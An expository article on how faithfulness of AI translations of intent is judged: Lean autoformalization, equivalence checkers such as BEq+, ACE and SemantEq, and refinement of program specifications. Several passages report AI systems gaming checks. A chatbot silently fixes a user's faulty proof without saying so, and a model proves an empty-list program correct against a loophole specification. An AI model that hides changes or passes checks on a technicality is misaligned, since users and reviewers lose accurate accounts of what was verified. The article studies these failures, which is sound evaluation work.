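# Pass/fail and graded judgments of faithfulness in checking AI translations of intent

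## The judgment being made and the forms it can take

In an AI translation of intent, an AI system puts what a person means into another form, such as a formal theorem, a program specification, an access policy, a summary or a finished task. The person supplies a *source*, which is the instruction, requirement or document whose meaning the translation should keep, and the system returns a *candidate*. Somebody then has to judge whether the candidate is *faithful*, meaning that it says exactly what the source means. The judge sometimes has a *reference* to compare it with, which is a trusted translation of the same source, but in much practical work nobody has written one.

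A candidate translation can look right and still differ from its source. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of formalized exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, gives an example. One exercise asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12, meaning how many copies of the element one must add up to reach zero. GPT-5 translated it into a formal statement that 0 has order 1, 1 has order 12, 2 has order 6, and so on. This statement supplies the answers that the exercise asks for and leaves only the proof to do.

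*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a programming example, the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A program specification can match only one of these readings, and the user may have meant the other.

A single small word can matter in a security policy. Suppose a company's rule is that only managers may approve large refunds. If an AI system writes a policy that gives managers this permission but doesn't deny it to other staff, the "only" has been lost. Summaries lose limits in a similar way, as when a trial's finding that a drug eased migraine in adults under fifty is summarized as "the drug eases migraine."

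When the source is an instruction, the candidate is often an action. For example, someone asks an assistant to clear old newsletters out of an inbox, and the assistant also deletes receipts from the same senders. In October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and faithfulness to human intent has since been the foundation of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec describes two opposite errors a model can make, which are following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

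### Valid proofs and faithful statements

Machines check more in mathematics than in any other field, so mathematics shows most clearly what they leave unchecked. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that mechanically checks definitions, theorem statements and proofs written by a person or an AI system. *Autoformalization* is machine translation of natural language into a formal language such as Lean.

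Lean can check whether a statement is well formed and whether a proof is valid. A statement is well formed if every name refers to something and every expression has the right type, so a statement that adds a number to a set fails. A proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Both checks compare formal text with formal rules, but judging faithfulness means comparing formal text with an English sentence, whose meaning depends on convention, context and what its writer had in mind. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) argue in *The Faithfulness Gap* that there is no executable bridge between the English and the formal text. For program specifications, Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

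A candidate can therefore pass both of Lean's tests and have no content. Lee and colleagues looked for formal statements whose conclusion is "True", a proposition that holds whatever the exercise asked, and in their data many statements that compile fall short of the exercise they translate. In February 2026, when many AI-written proofs of open problems were appearing, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a subtle error in the formal statement can allow a claim "to be proven on a technicality". Tao thought the risk was greatest where an AI system had written both the statement and the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a proof check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce formal proofs, covers compilation and axioms, then whether the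 work proves what its author claims.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a bad argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization without pointing out the change and returned a proof that compiled. The successful compilation was therefore no evidence that the argument they had submitted was valid.

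Bastounis and colleagues report the same thing at full scale in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper controls its output using four additional derivatives of the input function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but it means the check doesn't verify that step of the paper as written. Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the test for success, because the AI system revises its proof until Lean accepts some proof of the fixed statement, and nothing in that loop compares the reasoning with the original.

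Software has the same division. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that this proof does little to show whether the specification captures what the program was for.

### The sorting example

*Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. Sorting is simple enough to judge by eye but allows several different mistakes. In this example, the source is the requirement "return the list in ascending order".

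A specification, in the sense Yang and colleagues use, has two parts. The *precondition* states what must be true of the input, and the *postcondition* states how the output must relate to the input. Neither mentions how the program works. Suppose that the list holds orders from a shop and that the program sorts them by price. Write 5a for order *a* at price 5, so that 5a and 5c are different orders with equal prices. Four AI systems return four candidates:

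- **Exact.** The output is in ascending order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.
- **Sorted-only.** The output is in ascending order.
- **Stable.** The output meets both conditions of the exact candidate, and orders with equal prices keep the sequence they had in the input.
- **No-duplicates.** The postcondition is that of the exact candidate, but a precondition states that no two orders in the input have the same price.

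On the input [5a, 3b, 5c] the exact candidate allows two results, [3b, 5a, 5c] and [3b, 5c, 5a]. The stable candidate allows only [3b, 5a, 5c]. The sorted-only candidate allows both of these and a great deal more, including a list of orders that nobody placed, and the empty list satisfies it for every input. The no-duplicates candidate makes no promise about this input, because two of the prices are equal, so a program could return anything and still meet it. (For a list of plain numbers the stable and exact candidates would coincide, since nobody can tell one 5 from another.)

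The empty-list loophole also occurs in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met given specifications. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required the output to be sorted and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input *and* occurred once in the output. If the output is empty, both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every number, so the condition holds. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list and proved it correct. Lahiri describes a similar case in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for the common elements of two collections. Expert reviewers had labeled the specification "strong", yet the empty list satisfied it because it used "if" where it needed "if and only if".

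Unstated assumptions also occur in practice, often in less obvious places than a precondition. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) includes a specification for a tree-building task that worked only if the output was a list. The test program passed the output as a tree object, so the specification rejected correct results.

### Four forms of judgment

A *binary verdict* has two outcomes, faithful or unfaithful. Under the definition of faithfulness above, the exact candidate passes and the other three fail. The stable candidate's failure is less obvious, because every program that meets it also does what the source asked. A judge who asked "will this give me a sorted list?" would pass it.

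A *graded score* places the candidate on an ordered scale. Lee and colleagues had an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to rate or label an output, score each formal statement from 0 to 5. A 5 is perfect, a 3 means the main idea is there but some conditions are missing, and a 0 means the statement is vacuous or unrelated. The sorted-only candidate could reasonably get a 3 for its missing condition, or a 1 from a judge who noticed the empty list.

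A *proportion of satisfied checks* comes from putting a number of smaller questions to the candidate and counting the right answers. For a specification the natural checks are pairs of input and output which it ought to accept or reject. Take eight of them:

- For the input [5a, 3b, 5c], it should accept [3b, 5a, 5c] and [3b, 5c, 5a], and reject [5a, 3b, 5c], [3b, 5a] and the empty list.
- For the input [2a, 1b], it should accept [1b, 2a], and reject [2a, 1b] and [1b].

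The exact candidate passes all eight checks. The stable candidate passes seven and fails the other because it rejects [3b, 5c, 5a]. The sorted-only candidate passes five because it accepts the three outputs that are missing orders. The no-duplicates candidate also passes five because it accepts every output for the first input, including three wrong ones. These figures depend on the choice of checks. With the second input alone, the stable and no-duplicates candidates would both pass every check.

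Published measures build on this count. Lahiri alters correct outputs and reports the fraction of altered outputs that a specification rejects. Mohammad and Sheikh use statements that should or should not follow from the source, and give some kinds of mismatch more weight than others.

A *typed judgment* names the kind of each difference, and often its place and severity. The sorting example needs only three kinds. A *strengthening* requires more than the source does, a *weakening* requires less, and a *hidden assumption* is a condition the candidate depends on but the source does not state. One candidate may need several entries. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines an AI-written specification for a small program that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The postcondition was too weak, because it covered only lowercase input and restricted the result only to a range.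 The precondition was too strong, because it excluded valid characters such as "+". A verifier had accepted the specification without errors. Some typed schemes also link each entry to the text. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), the judge matches phrases of the source with parts of the Lean code, and has a separate label for places where the source leaves a choice open and reasonable readings lead to different verdicts.

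The table sets out what each form could report. The graded scores are only plausible values on the scale of Lee and colleagues.

| Candidate | Binary verdict | Graded score (0–5) | Checks passed | Typed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Faithful | 5 | 8 of 8 | No differences |
| Sorted-only | Unfaithful | 3 | 5 of 8 | Weakening: "same elements" is missing |
| Stable | Unfaithful | 4 | 7 of 8 | Strengthening: fixes the sequence of equal items |
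| No-duplicates | Unfaithful | 3 | 5 of 8 | Hidden assumption: no two items are equal |

One judge can give its judgment in more than one form. The LLM judge of Lee and colleagues returned a label, a score and a set of issue codes for every statement. Graded scores can also determine a pass/fail judgment. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a model scores several aspects of a formal statement between 0 and 1, and the system classifies the statement as faithful only if the total and every critical aspect exceed a threshold.

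### The two errors, and the person who has to decide

Any judgment that ends in a decision can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes an unfaithful candidate, as when a reviewer approves the sorted-only specification. A *false rejection* fails a faithful one. Mohammad and Sheikh measured both for their method on formal statements with known defects. It caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones.

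False rejections often come from differences in wording. In one example in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), the task is again to sort a list and remove duplicates. The reference asks for a rearrangement of the deduplicated input in nondecreasing order. The candidate asks for an output with no duplicates, in strictly ascending order, with the same members as the input. Both describe the same list, but exact matching gave the candidate 0, a measure of shared logical parts gave it 0.171 out of 1, and an automated search found no proof that the two were equivalent. Counting that last result as a fail would have rejected a good specification. In many cases, there is also no single correct wording to compare with. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) draws 227 statements from mathematics textbooks that contain no formal code, and allows that one statement may have several faithful versions in Lean.

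How much an error matters depends on who receives the candidate. The no-duplicates specification is harmless to a programmer whose prices never repeat, but unusable for one who runs a shop with many five-dollar items. Someone who wants any correct sort may be happy with the stable candidate, but it would rule out a faster program that doesn't keep equal items in their original order. The same holds for a mathematician about to cite a theorem or a manager about to switch on a refund policy. All of these people have to decide whether to rely on the output, reject it, or get it repaired. Which of the four forms of judgment best helps them decide?

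## Equivalence as the condition for a pass

A pass/fail verdict is easy to act on, but it needs a condition that either holds or fails. When a reference exists, the obvious condition is that the candidate is equivalent to it. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) builds equivalence into the definition of the task by requiring anyone who sets up an autoformalization problem to supply a "semantic equivalence criterion", which specifies when a formal expression preserves the meaning of the informal one. The definition leaves the choice of criterion open, and researchers have chosen very different ones, so a candidate that passes under one can fail under another.

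### Four relations between formal statements

Let R be the reference and C the candidate, both written in Lean. Four relations between them, from the strictest to the loosest, are:

- **Identical text.** R and C are the same string of characters, ignoring spaces.
- **Identical syntax after elaboration.** Elaboration is the step in which Lean turns what someone typed into a complete internal expression, filling in types, omitted arguments and full names. R and C must have the same internal expression.
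- **Structure-aware equivalence.** Under one matching of the variables, the premises of R are equivalent to the premises of C, and the conclusion of R is equivalent to the conclusion of C. Statements without premises must agree relation by relation.
- **Logical equivalence.** R → C and C → R are both provable.

Each relation implies the next, provided that R and C use the same imports and settings. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, introduced the third relation and showed that it lies between the second and the fourth. None of the implications runs backwards, as these pairs show (the variables are natural numbers):

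| Pair of statements | Same text | Same syntax | Structure-aware | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theorem written with "card G" and with "Fintype.card G", the short and full names of one function | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "If x > 0 then x + y > 0" and "if b > 0 then a + b > 0" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| P → Q and P → (P ∧ Q) | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem | No | No | No | Yes |

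Comparing a translation's text with its reference is a nearly useless test of equivalence. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), four experts labeled 200 machine-translated undergraduate exercises as equivalent or not to their references. Text comparison accepted none of the 70 they judged equivalent.

Lean also has a built-in notion of sameness, *definitional equality*, which holds when Lean can turn one expression into the other by mechanical steps such as renaming variables and unfolding definitions. Because of how Lean defines addition, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n, but 0 + n is not. The definitional equality test accepted 8 of the 70 pairs. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), it accepted 36% of the equivalent pairs among competition problems and 6% among undergraduate exercises.

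### Proving each statement from the other

Evaluators that want to accept ordinary rewording have mostly started from logical equivalence and limited the proofs they allow. Liu and colleagues call their version BEq, for "bidirectional extended definitional equivalence". It works as follows:

1. Assume R as a theorem, using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and set C as the goal.
2. Run a Lean command that searches for one known result that settles the goal.
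3. If this fails, have a language model write several short proofs. It may use only eleven of Lean's *tactics*, the commands from which people build proofs.
4. If one of the proofs compiles and uses R, conclude that C follows from R.
5. Swap R and C and repeat. Accept the pair only if both directions succeed.

One of Liu and colleagues' pairs concerns the theorem that a group with an even number of elements contains a non-identity element that is its own inverse. In one version, the premise is that the group's size is even, and in the other, that its size leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof converts one premise into the other and then applies the assumed theorem. They deliberately keep the proofs short because they take equivalence in the everyday sense to be something a person can see quickly.

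BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the 130 that weren't equivalent. The best language model tested as a judge, using a vote over sixteen answers, accepted 60 of the equivalent pairs but also 25 of the others.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes BEq+, which replaces the language model with fixed strategies, so it gives the same result every time and runs on an ordinary processor. In each direction, it first runs the same search command as BEq. If that fails, it lines up the two conclusions and tries to derive the assumed statement's premises from those of the goal. If that also fails, it tries to prove the assumed statement's conclusion as a new fact and finish the proof from there.

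*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 machine translations of undergraduate exercises, each with a reference and a human label for whether it is faithful to the English. Of the translations BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were faithful, but it accepted only 48.3% of the faithful ones. The share of faithful translations it accepted fell from 62.5% for references under 115 characters to 29.6% for those over 165, probably because longer statements have more clauses to prove equivalent.

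A test that rejects half of the faithful translations is a poor basis for rejecting any particular one, but it can still rank translation systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, the BEq+ pass rate correlated at 0.974 with human-judged accuracy, compared with 0.655 for the share of statements that compile.

### "Not proved equivalent" and "proved inequivalent"

A failed search may mean that the statements differ, but it may also mean that the proof needs a tactic outside the permitted list or more time than the search had. BEq wrongly rejected 19 pairs in the expert-labeled set. Liu and colleagues attribute ten of these rejections to the language model's failure to find a proof. The other nine came from gaps between informal and formal mathematics, such as when one statement represents a collection as a set and the other as its own type.

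BEq and BEq+ report "not equivalent" when they find no proof that the two statements are equivalent. Neither tries to prove ¬(R ↔ C), which would be needed to show that the statements are not logically equivalent. A failed search therefore doesn't support a user's conclusion that the translation is unfaithful.

If R and C are both theorems, their proofs together prove R ↔ C, so a proof of ¬(R ↔ C) can't exist unless mathematics is inconsistent. A perfect prover would therefore accept every pair of theorems, whatever they were about.

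### One plus one and Fermat's Last Theorem

Yu and colleagues give an extreme example:

1 + 1 = 2 ↔ Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published a Lean proof of it in September 2026, so Lean has now checked both this theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2 implies Fermat's Last Theorem, one can ignore the assumption and cite the Lean proof. To prove the converse, one can ignore Fermat's Last Theorem and compute 1 + 1. Both proofs are valid, so the two statements are equivalent, but neither is a translation of the other.

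Actual false acceptances can look more ordinary. One ProofNetVerif reference states that if an integer *a* divides an integer *b* among the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form x + yi, where x and y are integers), then *a* divides *b* among the ordinary integers. BEq+ accepted a candidate stating only that if *a* divides *b*, then *a* divides *b*, which is a tautology.

The sorting example has the same problem if we turn each specification into a theorem of the form "some program meets this specification". A stable sorting program meets all four specifications, so all four theorems are true and therefore logically equivalent, including the one for the sorted-only candidate. We can avoid this by checking whether the specifications themselves allow the same outputs for every input. For the input [5a, 3b, 5c], the empty list satisfies the sorted-only candidate but not the exact one, so the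 two differ. Logical equivalence is informative here because a specification holds for some outputs and fails for others, so a prover can't establish the equivalence by proving each side separately.

With theorem statements, a weak prover hides the problem because it often can't prove C without R, so when it proves C from R, it has probably used R. A strong prover can prove C without R. Yu and colleagues ran BEq+ with three kinds of proof search on the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labeled as not equivalent. BEq+ accepted 2 pairs with its original strategies, 4 with Aesop (a standard proof-search tool for Lean), and 16 with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

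Sixteen out of 2,236 is still under 1%, and the stronger search with GPT-5.6 Luna let BEq+ accept about 65 more of 787 faithful pairs than its original strategies did. The results are worse for near misses. In *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove both directions for 104 pairs that were originally labeled equivalent but that a later review found were not. Of these pairs, 102 came from ProofNetVerif. When prompted only for proofs that compile, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 43 or 45 of the 104, depending on the prompt's wording.

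A growing library has the same effect as a stronger prover. While a problem is open, nobody can prove its statement outright, so a proof that two versions imply each other is evidence that they're related. Once both versions are theorems, such a proof is no longer evidence of this, because each version can be proved without the other.

### Comparing premises with premises

Yu and colleagues responded by changing the relation. Structure-aware equivalence puts each statement into a standard form, with the quantified variables first, then the premises H₁, …, Hₘ, then the conclusion K. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the variables of R and those of C. Matched variables must have the same type and the same quantifier ("for all" or "there exists"), and the matching must respect the order of variables that depend on one another. If both statements have premises, one matching has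 to make both of these provable for all values of the variables, where the primed letters belong to C:

- (H₁ ∧ … ∧ Hₘ) ↔ (H′₁ ∧ … ∧ H′ₖ)
- K ↔ K′

In the table's second pair, matching x with b and y with a gives b > 0 ↔ b > 0 for the premises and b + a > 0 ↔ a + b > 0 for the conclusions. Both are easy to prove.

If neither statement has premises, the rule is stricter. The two must assert the same relation between equal quantities, although "a < b" may become "b > a", so "a < b" and "a + 1 < b + 1" count as different statements. If only one of the two has premises, they aren't equivalent.

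This distinguishes 1 + 1 = 2 from Fermat's Last Theorem, because the first has no variables to match with a, b, c and n. It also distinguishes the four sorting theorems from each other, because the exact theorem joins two conditions with "and", the sorted-only theorem has one, the stable theorem has three, and the no-duplicates theorem has a premise.

The drawback is that some harmless rewordings fail. For example, let P be "n is divisible by 4" and Q be "n is even". Then P → Q means that if n is divisible by 4, it is even, and P → (P ∧ Q) means that if n is divisible by 4, it is divisible by 4 and even. These two statements are logically equivalent. But the relation compares their conclusions without assuming the premise, and for n = 2 the conclusion "even" is true while "divisible by 4 and even" is false. A statement and its contrapositive (¬Q → ¬P) count as different for the same reason.

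The definition also does not completely remove the Fermat problem. For natural numbers x, the statements "if x > 0 then x + 0 = x" and "if x > 0 then x ≤ x²" have identical premises, and both conclusions are true for every x. The conclusions are therefore provably equivalent, so the two statements count as the same. Yu and colleagues mention that one could also apply the structural comparison inside premises and conclusions, which would accept fewer rewordings.

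### A test with three outcomes

ACE, the evaluator that Yu and colleagues built on this relation, reports one of three outcomes. *Certified equivalent* means that Lean has checked a proof that some matching works. *Certified inequivalent* means that the structures can't match, or that ACE has ruled out every matching. Everything else is *inconclusive*, including when the search ran out of time. A stronger prover lets ACE settle more pairs but doesn't change what each outcome means.

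Yu and colleagues compared ACE with BEq+ and with LeanScorer, in which a language model scores the parts of a candidate against the English source. They used two sets of 50 pairs of statements, which GPT-5.6 Luna proposed and people reviewed. The first set pairs unrelated statements that Lean can prove equivalent, such as n · 1 = n for a natural number and s = s for a string of text. BEq+ accepted 94 to 96% of these pairs, LeanScorer accepted 4%, and ACE accepted none. The second set contains small edits that change the meaning, such as restricting a theorem about all groups to commutative groups. LeanScorer accepted 42% of these edits. ACE accepted none, certifying 74% as inequivalent and leaving 26% inconclusive.

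These sets show that the failures exist but don't measure how common they are. The first contains only pairs whose equivalence Lean had already proved, so a test of logical equivalence was bound to accept nearly all of them. ProofNetVerif better represents ordinary translations. Yu and colleagues reviewed the pairs it labels equivalent and agreed with 787 of the labels but not the other 340. The table shows how many pairs each of the three evaluators accepted when using GPT-5.6 Luna.

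| Evaluator | Agreed equivalent (787) | Disputed (340) | Labeled not equivalent (2,236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BEq+ | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| LeanScorer | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

ACE almost never accepts a bad translation, but it often fails to accept good ones. Of the 787 agreed pairs, it left 9.5% inconclusive and certified 31.9% as inequivalent. In one pair certified as inequivalent, the reference assumes that x is nilpotent and the candidate assumes that some power of x is zero, which is the definition of nilpotent. Unfolding the definition introduces an extra variable, the exponent, which ACE cannot match to anything in the reference. The certificate therefore proves only that the two statements are not equivalent in ACE's structure-aware sense, and a pass/fail judge that relied on it would wrongly reject nearly a third of these faithful translations.

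### Restricting the proof

Li and colleagues define a relation called SemantEq, which limits how one statement may turn into the other. Each must lead to the other through a chain of permitted steps, of four kinds:

- rearranging the logical parts of the statement, for example by swapping the two sides of an "and";
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's mathematical library;
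- adding a variable, or putting a particular value in place of one;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and".

A weakening gives a chain in only one direction, so the pair fails unless another chain leads back. Any pair that passes is also logically equivalent.

To apply the definition, their programs inspect the finished proof that Lean checks. One check removes the assumed statement and reruns the accepting step. If the goal still closes, the program discards the proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "from" 1 + 1 = 2 would fail this check because it doesn't need the assumption.

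Li and colleagues compared their own search with BEq+ on the ProofNetVerif test pairs, using labels they had corrected. Their search accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent ones. BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 4.2% of its acceptances were wrong. They also assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to test the checks, half of them written for the purpose. BEq+ accepted 54 of these pairs, and their search accepted none.

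The same approach makes a strong prover useful. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and a separate program audit them. The audit accepted none of the 104 near misses, even when the model had produced two compiling proofs. With the best of four prompts, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for their own search.

A rejection still means only that no proof passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also has a gap. Some equivalences in the library hold only under certain conditions. If other library results meet those conditions, a rewriting step can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. The programs add restrictions to prevent this, so an acceptance is good evidence of a faithful rewording but doesn't prove it.

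### Choosing the relation

Structure-aware equivalence and SemantEq are both attempts at a middle ground between syntax and logic, but they give different verdicts on P → Q and P → (P ∧ Q). For simple statements P and Q, SemantEq's rearrangement step turns one into the other, because they have the same parts and are true in the same cases. Structure-aware equivalence counts them as different. Both verdicts are binary and follow correctly from their definitions, so "pass/fail" covers a family of criteria, and a "pass" means little unless the reader knows which one the judge used.

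The choice can change results a great deal. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) uses two judges to compare the same formal statements with the same references. One is Claude Opus 4.7, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one statement's syntax tree into the other's, with a cutoff for a pass. Among translations that a system had revised or selected using Lean's error checks, Claude judged about 70% correct, and the tree measure's figure was 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Much of the gap arose because satisfying Lean had forced changes in form, which the tree measure counted as differences.

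All of these tests also depend on the reference being correct. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 references in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, the exercise collection behind ProofNetVerif. Even in the corrected collection, Dai and colleagues found a faulty reference for the exercise of proving that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference adds up the wrong terms, so a correct translation isn't equivalent to it and fails.

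A correct reference doesn't determine which differences matter. "The function f is constant" could mean that any two values of f agree, or that there is some value which f always takes. These readings are equivalent unless f has no inputs and no possible outputs. In that case, the first is true because f has no values that could differ, but the second is false because there is no value for f to take. Most people who call a function constant have never thought about this case, so a judge has to decide for them whether it counts.

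The 340 disputed pairs in ProofNetVerif involve many decisions of this kind. In one pair, the reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n, and the candidate states the same for every odd integer. ProofNetVerif's annotators compared the candidate with the English exercise and called it faithful. Yu and colleagues compared it with the reference and called it a different statement because it also covers negative numbers. Both versions can be proved in Lean, but that doesn't settle whether the writer of the exercise meant "odd" to include negative numbers.

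## Strengthening and weakening

In the odd-number exercise, the candidate is a strengthening of the reference. Its claim about integers includes the reference's claim about natural numbers, while deriving the integer claim from the natural-number claim takes a short extra step (n and −n have the same square). A verdict of "different" does not show this direction, which often determines whether a wrong translation does any harm.

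### Refinement

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave axioms and rules for proving properties of programs. The basic claim, written P {Q} R, is that if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when it finishes. The claim stays true if we replace P with a condition that implies P, or R with a condition that R implies. So a program that meets one specification also meets every specification that assumes more about the input or requires less of the output.

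*Refinement* is the corresponding relation between specifications. T refines S if every program that meets T also meets S, so T can safely replace S. Books by Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan develop theories of programming around this idea. Liskov and Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* similarly requires that any property provable about objects of a general type also hold for objects of its subtypes.

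Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, define refinement with nothing but sets. They treat the precondition as a set of permitted inputs and the postcondition as a relation that pairs inputs with acceptable outputs. T refines S if both of these hold:

- T permits every input that S permits, and possibly more.
- For each input that S permits, T accepts only outputs that S also accepts.

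In other words, T's precondition is the same or weaker, and its postcondition is the same or stronger. Meyer and Weber proved that refinement is a partial order, using a proof assistant to check every step. Every specification refines itself, if A refines B and B refines C then A refines C, and two specifications that refine each other are equivalent. Equivalent specifications needn't be identical, because one may list outputs for inputs that its own precondition rules out.

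For any pair of specifications there are then four possible outcomes:

- **Equivalent:** each refines the other.
- **Stronger:** the first refines the second, but not the reverse.
- **Weaker:** the second refines the first, but not the reverse.
- **Incomparable:** neither refines the other.

The stable sorting candidate is stronger than the exact one, since it permits the same inputs and accepts fewer outputs. The sorted-only candidate is weaker than the exact one, since it accepts more outputs. The no-duplicates candidate is also weaker, because it permits fewer inputs. These last two are incomparable, because only the sorted-only candidate requires anything on a list with two equal prices, but only the no-duplicates candidate requires the output to keep all the orders on a list without equal prices.

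A candidate can also be too strong in one respect and too weak in another, which makes it incomparable with its source. For example, a specification that requires a stable sort but only covers lists of up to a thousand orders is too strict about ties and places no requirements on longer lists.

Strengthening a specification keeps its guarantees but can leave nothing that a programmer could build. The strongest specification permits every input and accepts no output, so it refines every specification, but no program can meet it. Meyer and Weber therefore reserve the word "implementation" for a refinement that has an acceptable output for every permitted input. They cite Shaoying Liu's criticism that Morgan's laws allow a feasible operation to become an infeasible one.

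### Why an added premise weakens the whole

Making a premise more demanding weakens the whole statement, though people easily get this backwards. For example, "if n is odd and prime, then 8 divides n² − 1" is weaker than "if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1", because it covers fewer numbers and follows from the shorter statement. In symbols, A → B implies (A ∧ C) → B, whatever C is.

Meyer and Weber prove the same rule for programs, that every specification refines the version of itself with a narrower precondition. They also define a second order, *specialization*, in which the new version again has a stronger postcondition but permits fewer inputs. The no-duplicates candidate is a specialization of the exact one, so under that order it would count as the stronger of the two instead of the weaker. Some of the literature, including work by Hoare and colleagues, calls specialization "refinement".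 A report that calls a candidate "stronger" therefore needs to make clear which order it uses, and this one always uses refinement as defined by Meyer and Weber.

The case-swapping specification from *Spec-Harness* has a weak postcondition and a strong precondition. Both mistakes weaken the specification, so they do not offset each other.

Leaving out part of a conclusion also weakens a statement. According to one exercise in a classic analysis textbook, any positive whole number can be weighed in exactly one way using weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on and both pans of a balance. Aristotle, an automated theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved that a way exists but omitted the claim that it is the only one. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports that Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6% of 823 exercises from the book but stated the right theorem for only 67.3%. Since igorrivin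 promotes a competing system, the rate deserves some caution, but the example is easy to check.

### Enforcing a formula and relying on it

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue that whether it is worse for a formula to be too strong or too weak depends on how it will be used. If a checker will enforce the formula by rejecting any program or configuration that fails it, the formula must be *sufficient* for the source, so that whatever passes also satisfies the source. If someone will rely on the formula by assuming it holds of a thing that another person built to the source, it must be *necessary*, so that the source guarantees it. Neither use requires the formula to be equivalent to the source.

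Applied to the sorting candidates, this gives:

| Candidate | Compared with the exact one | Enforced on a sorting program | Relied on by other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equivalent | Safe | Safe |
| Stable | Stronger | Safe, but rejects some correct programs | Unsafe: equal items may change places |
| Sorted-only | Weaker | Unsafe: accepts a program that returns the empty list | Safe, but no assurance that items survive |
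| No-duplicates | Weaker | Unsafe: accepts any output when two prices are equal | Safe, but no help when prices are equal |

A pass/fail judge would fail all of the last three candidates. Yet a team testing an AI-written sorting program could use the stable candidate without risk of accepting a bad program. A team whose own code uses the sorted list could use either of the weaker candidates.

The same distinction explains why refinement treats preconditions and postconditions in opposite ways. A programmer must satisfy the postcondition but can rely on the precondition. The no-duplicates precondition is unsafe because it lets the programmer rely on something the source never guaranteed.

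Often one formula has to serve as both a requirement and an assumption, as when a supplier must meet a specification and customers build on it. That formula is safe only if it is equivalent to the source. Alternatively, the two sides can use different formulas, as Acar and Goldweber suggest for a payment service. The provider enforces a formula at least as strong as the source, while the customers assume one no stronger than the source.

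### Conjectures that a model may prove or refute

Mathematics has a case in which nobody can know in advance which direction is safe. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each conjecture has a formal statement in Lean, and a model succeeds by proving either the statement or its negation. If the formal statement isn't equivalent to the original conjecture, the value of a success depends on which of the two the model proves:

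| Formal statement | The model proves it | The model refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the conjecture | The conjecture is true | The conjecture stays open |
| Weaker than the conjecture | The conjecture stays open | The conjecture is false |

Strengthening a statement is safe if the result is a proof, and weakening it is safe if the result is a refutation, but whoever writes the formal statement doesn't know whether it will be proved or refuted. Within the fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuted one conjecture and proved another. Over a larger set of attempts, it refuted two and proved three.

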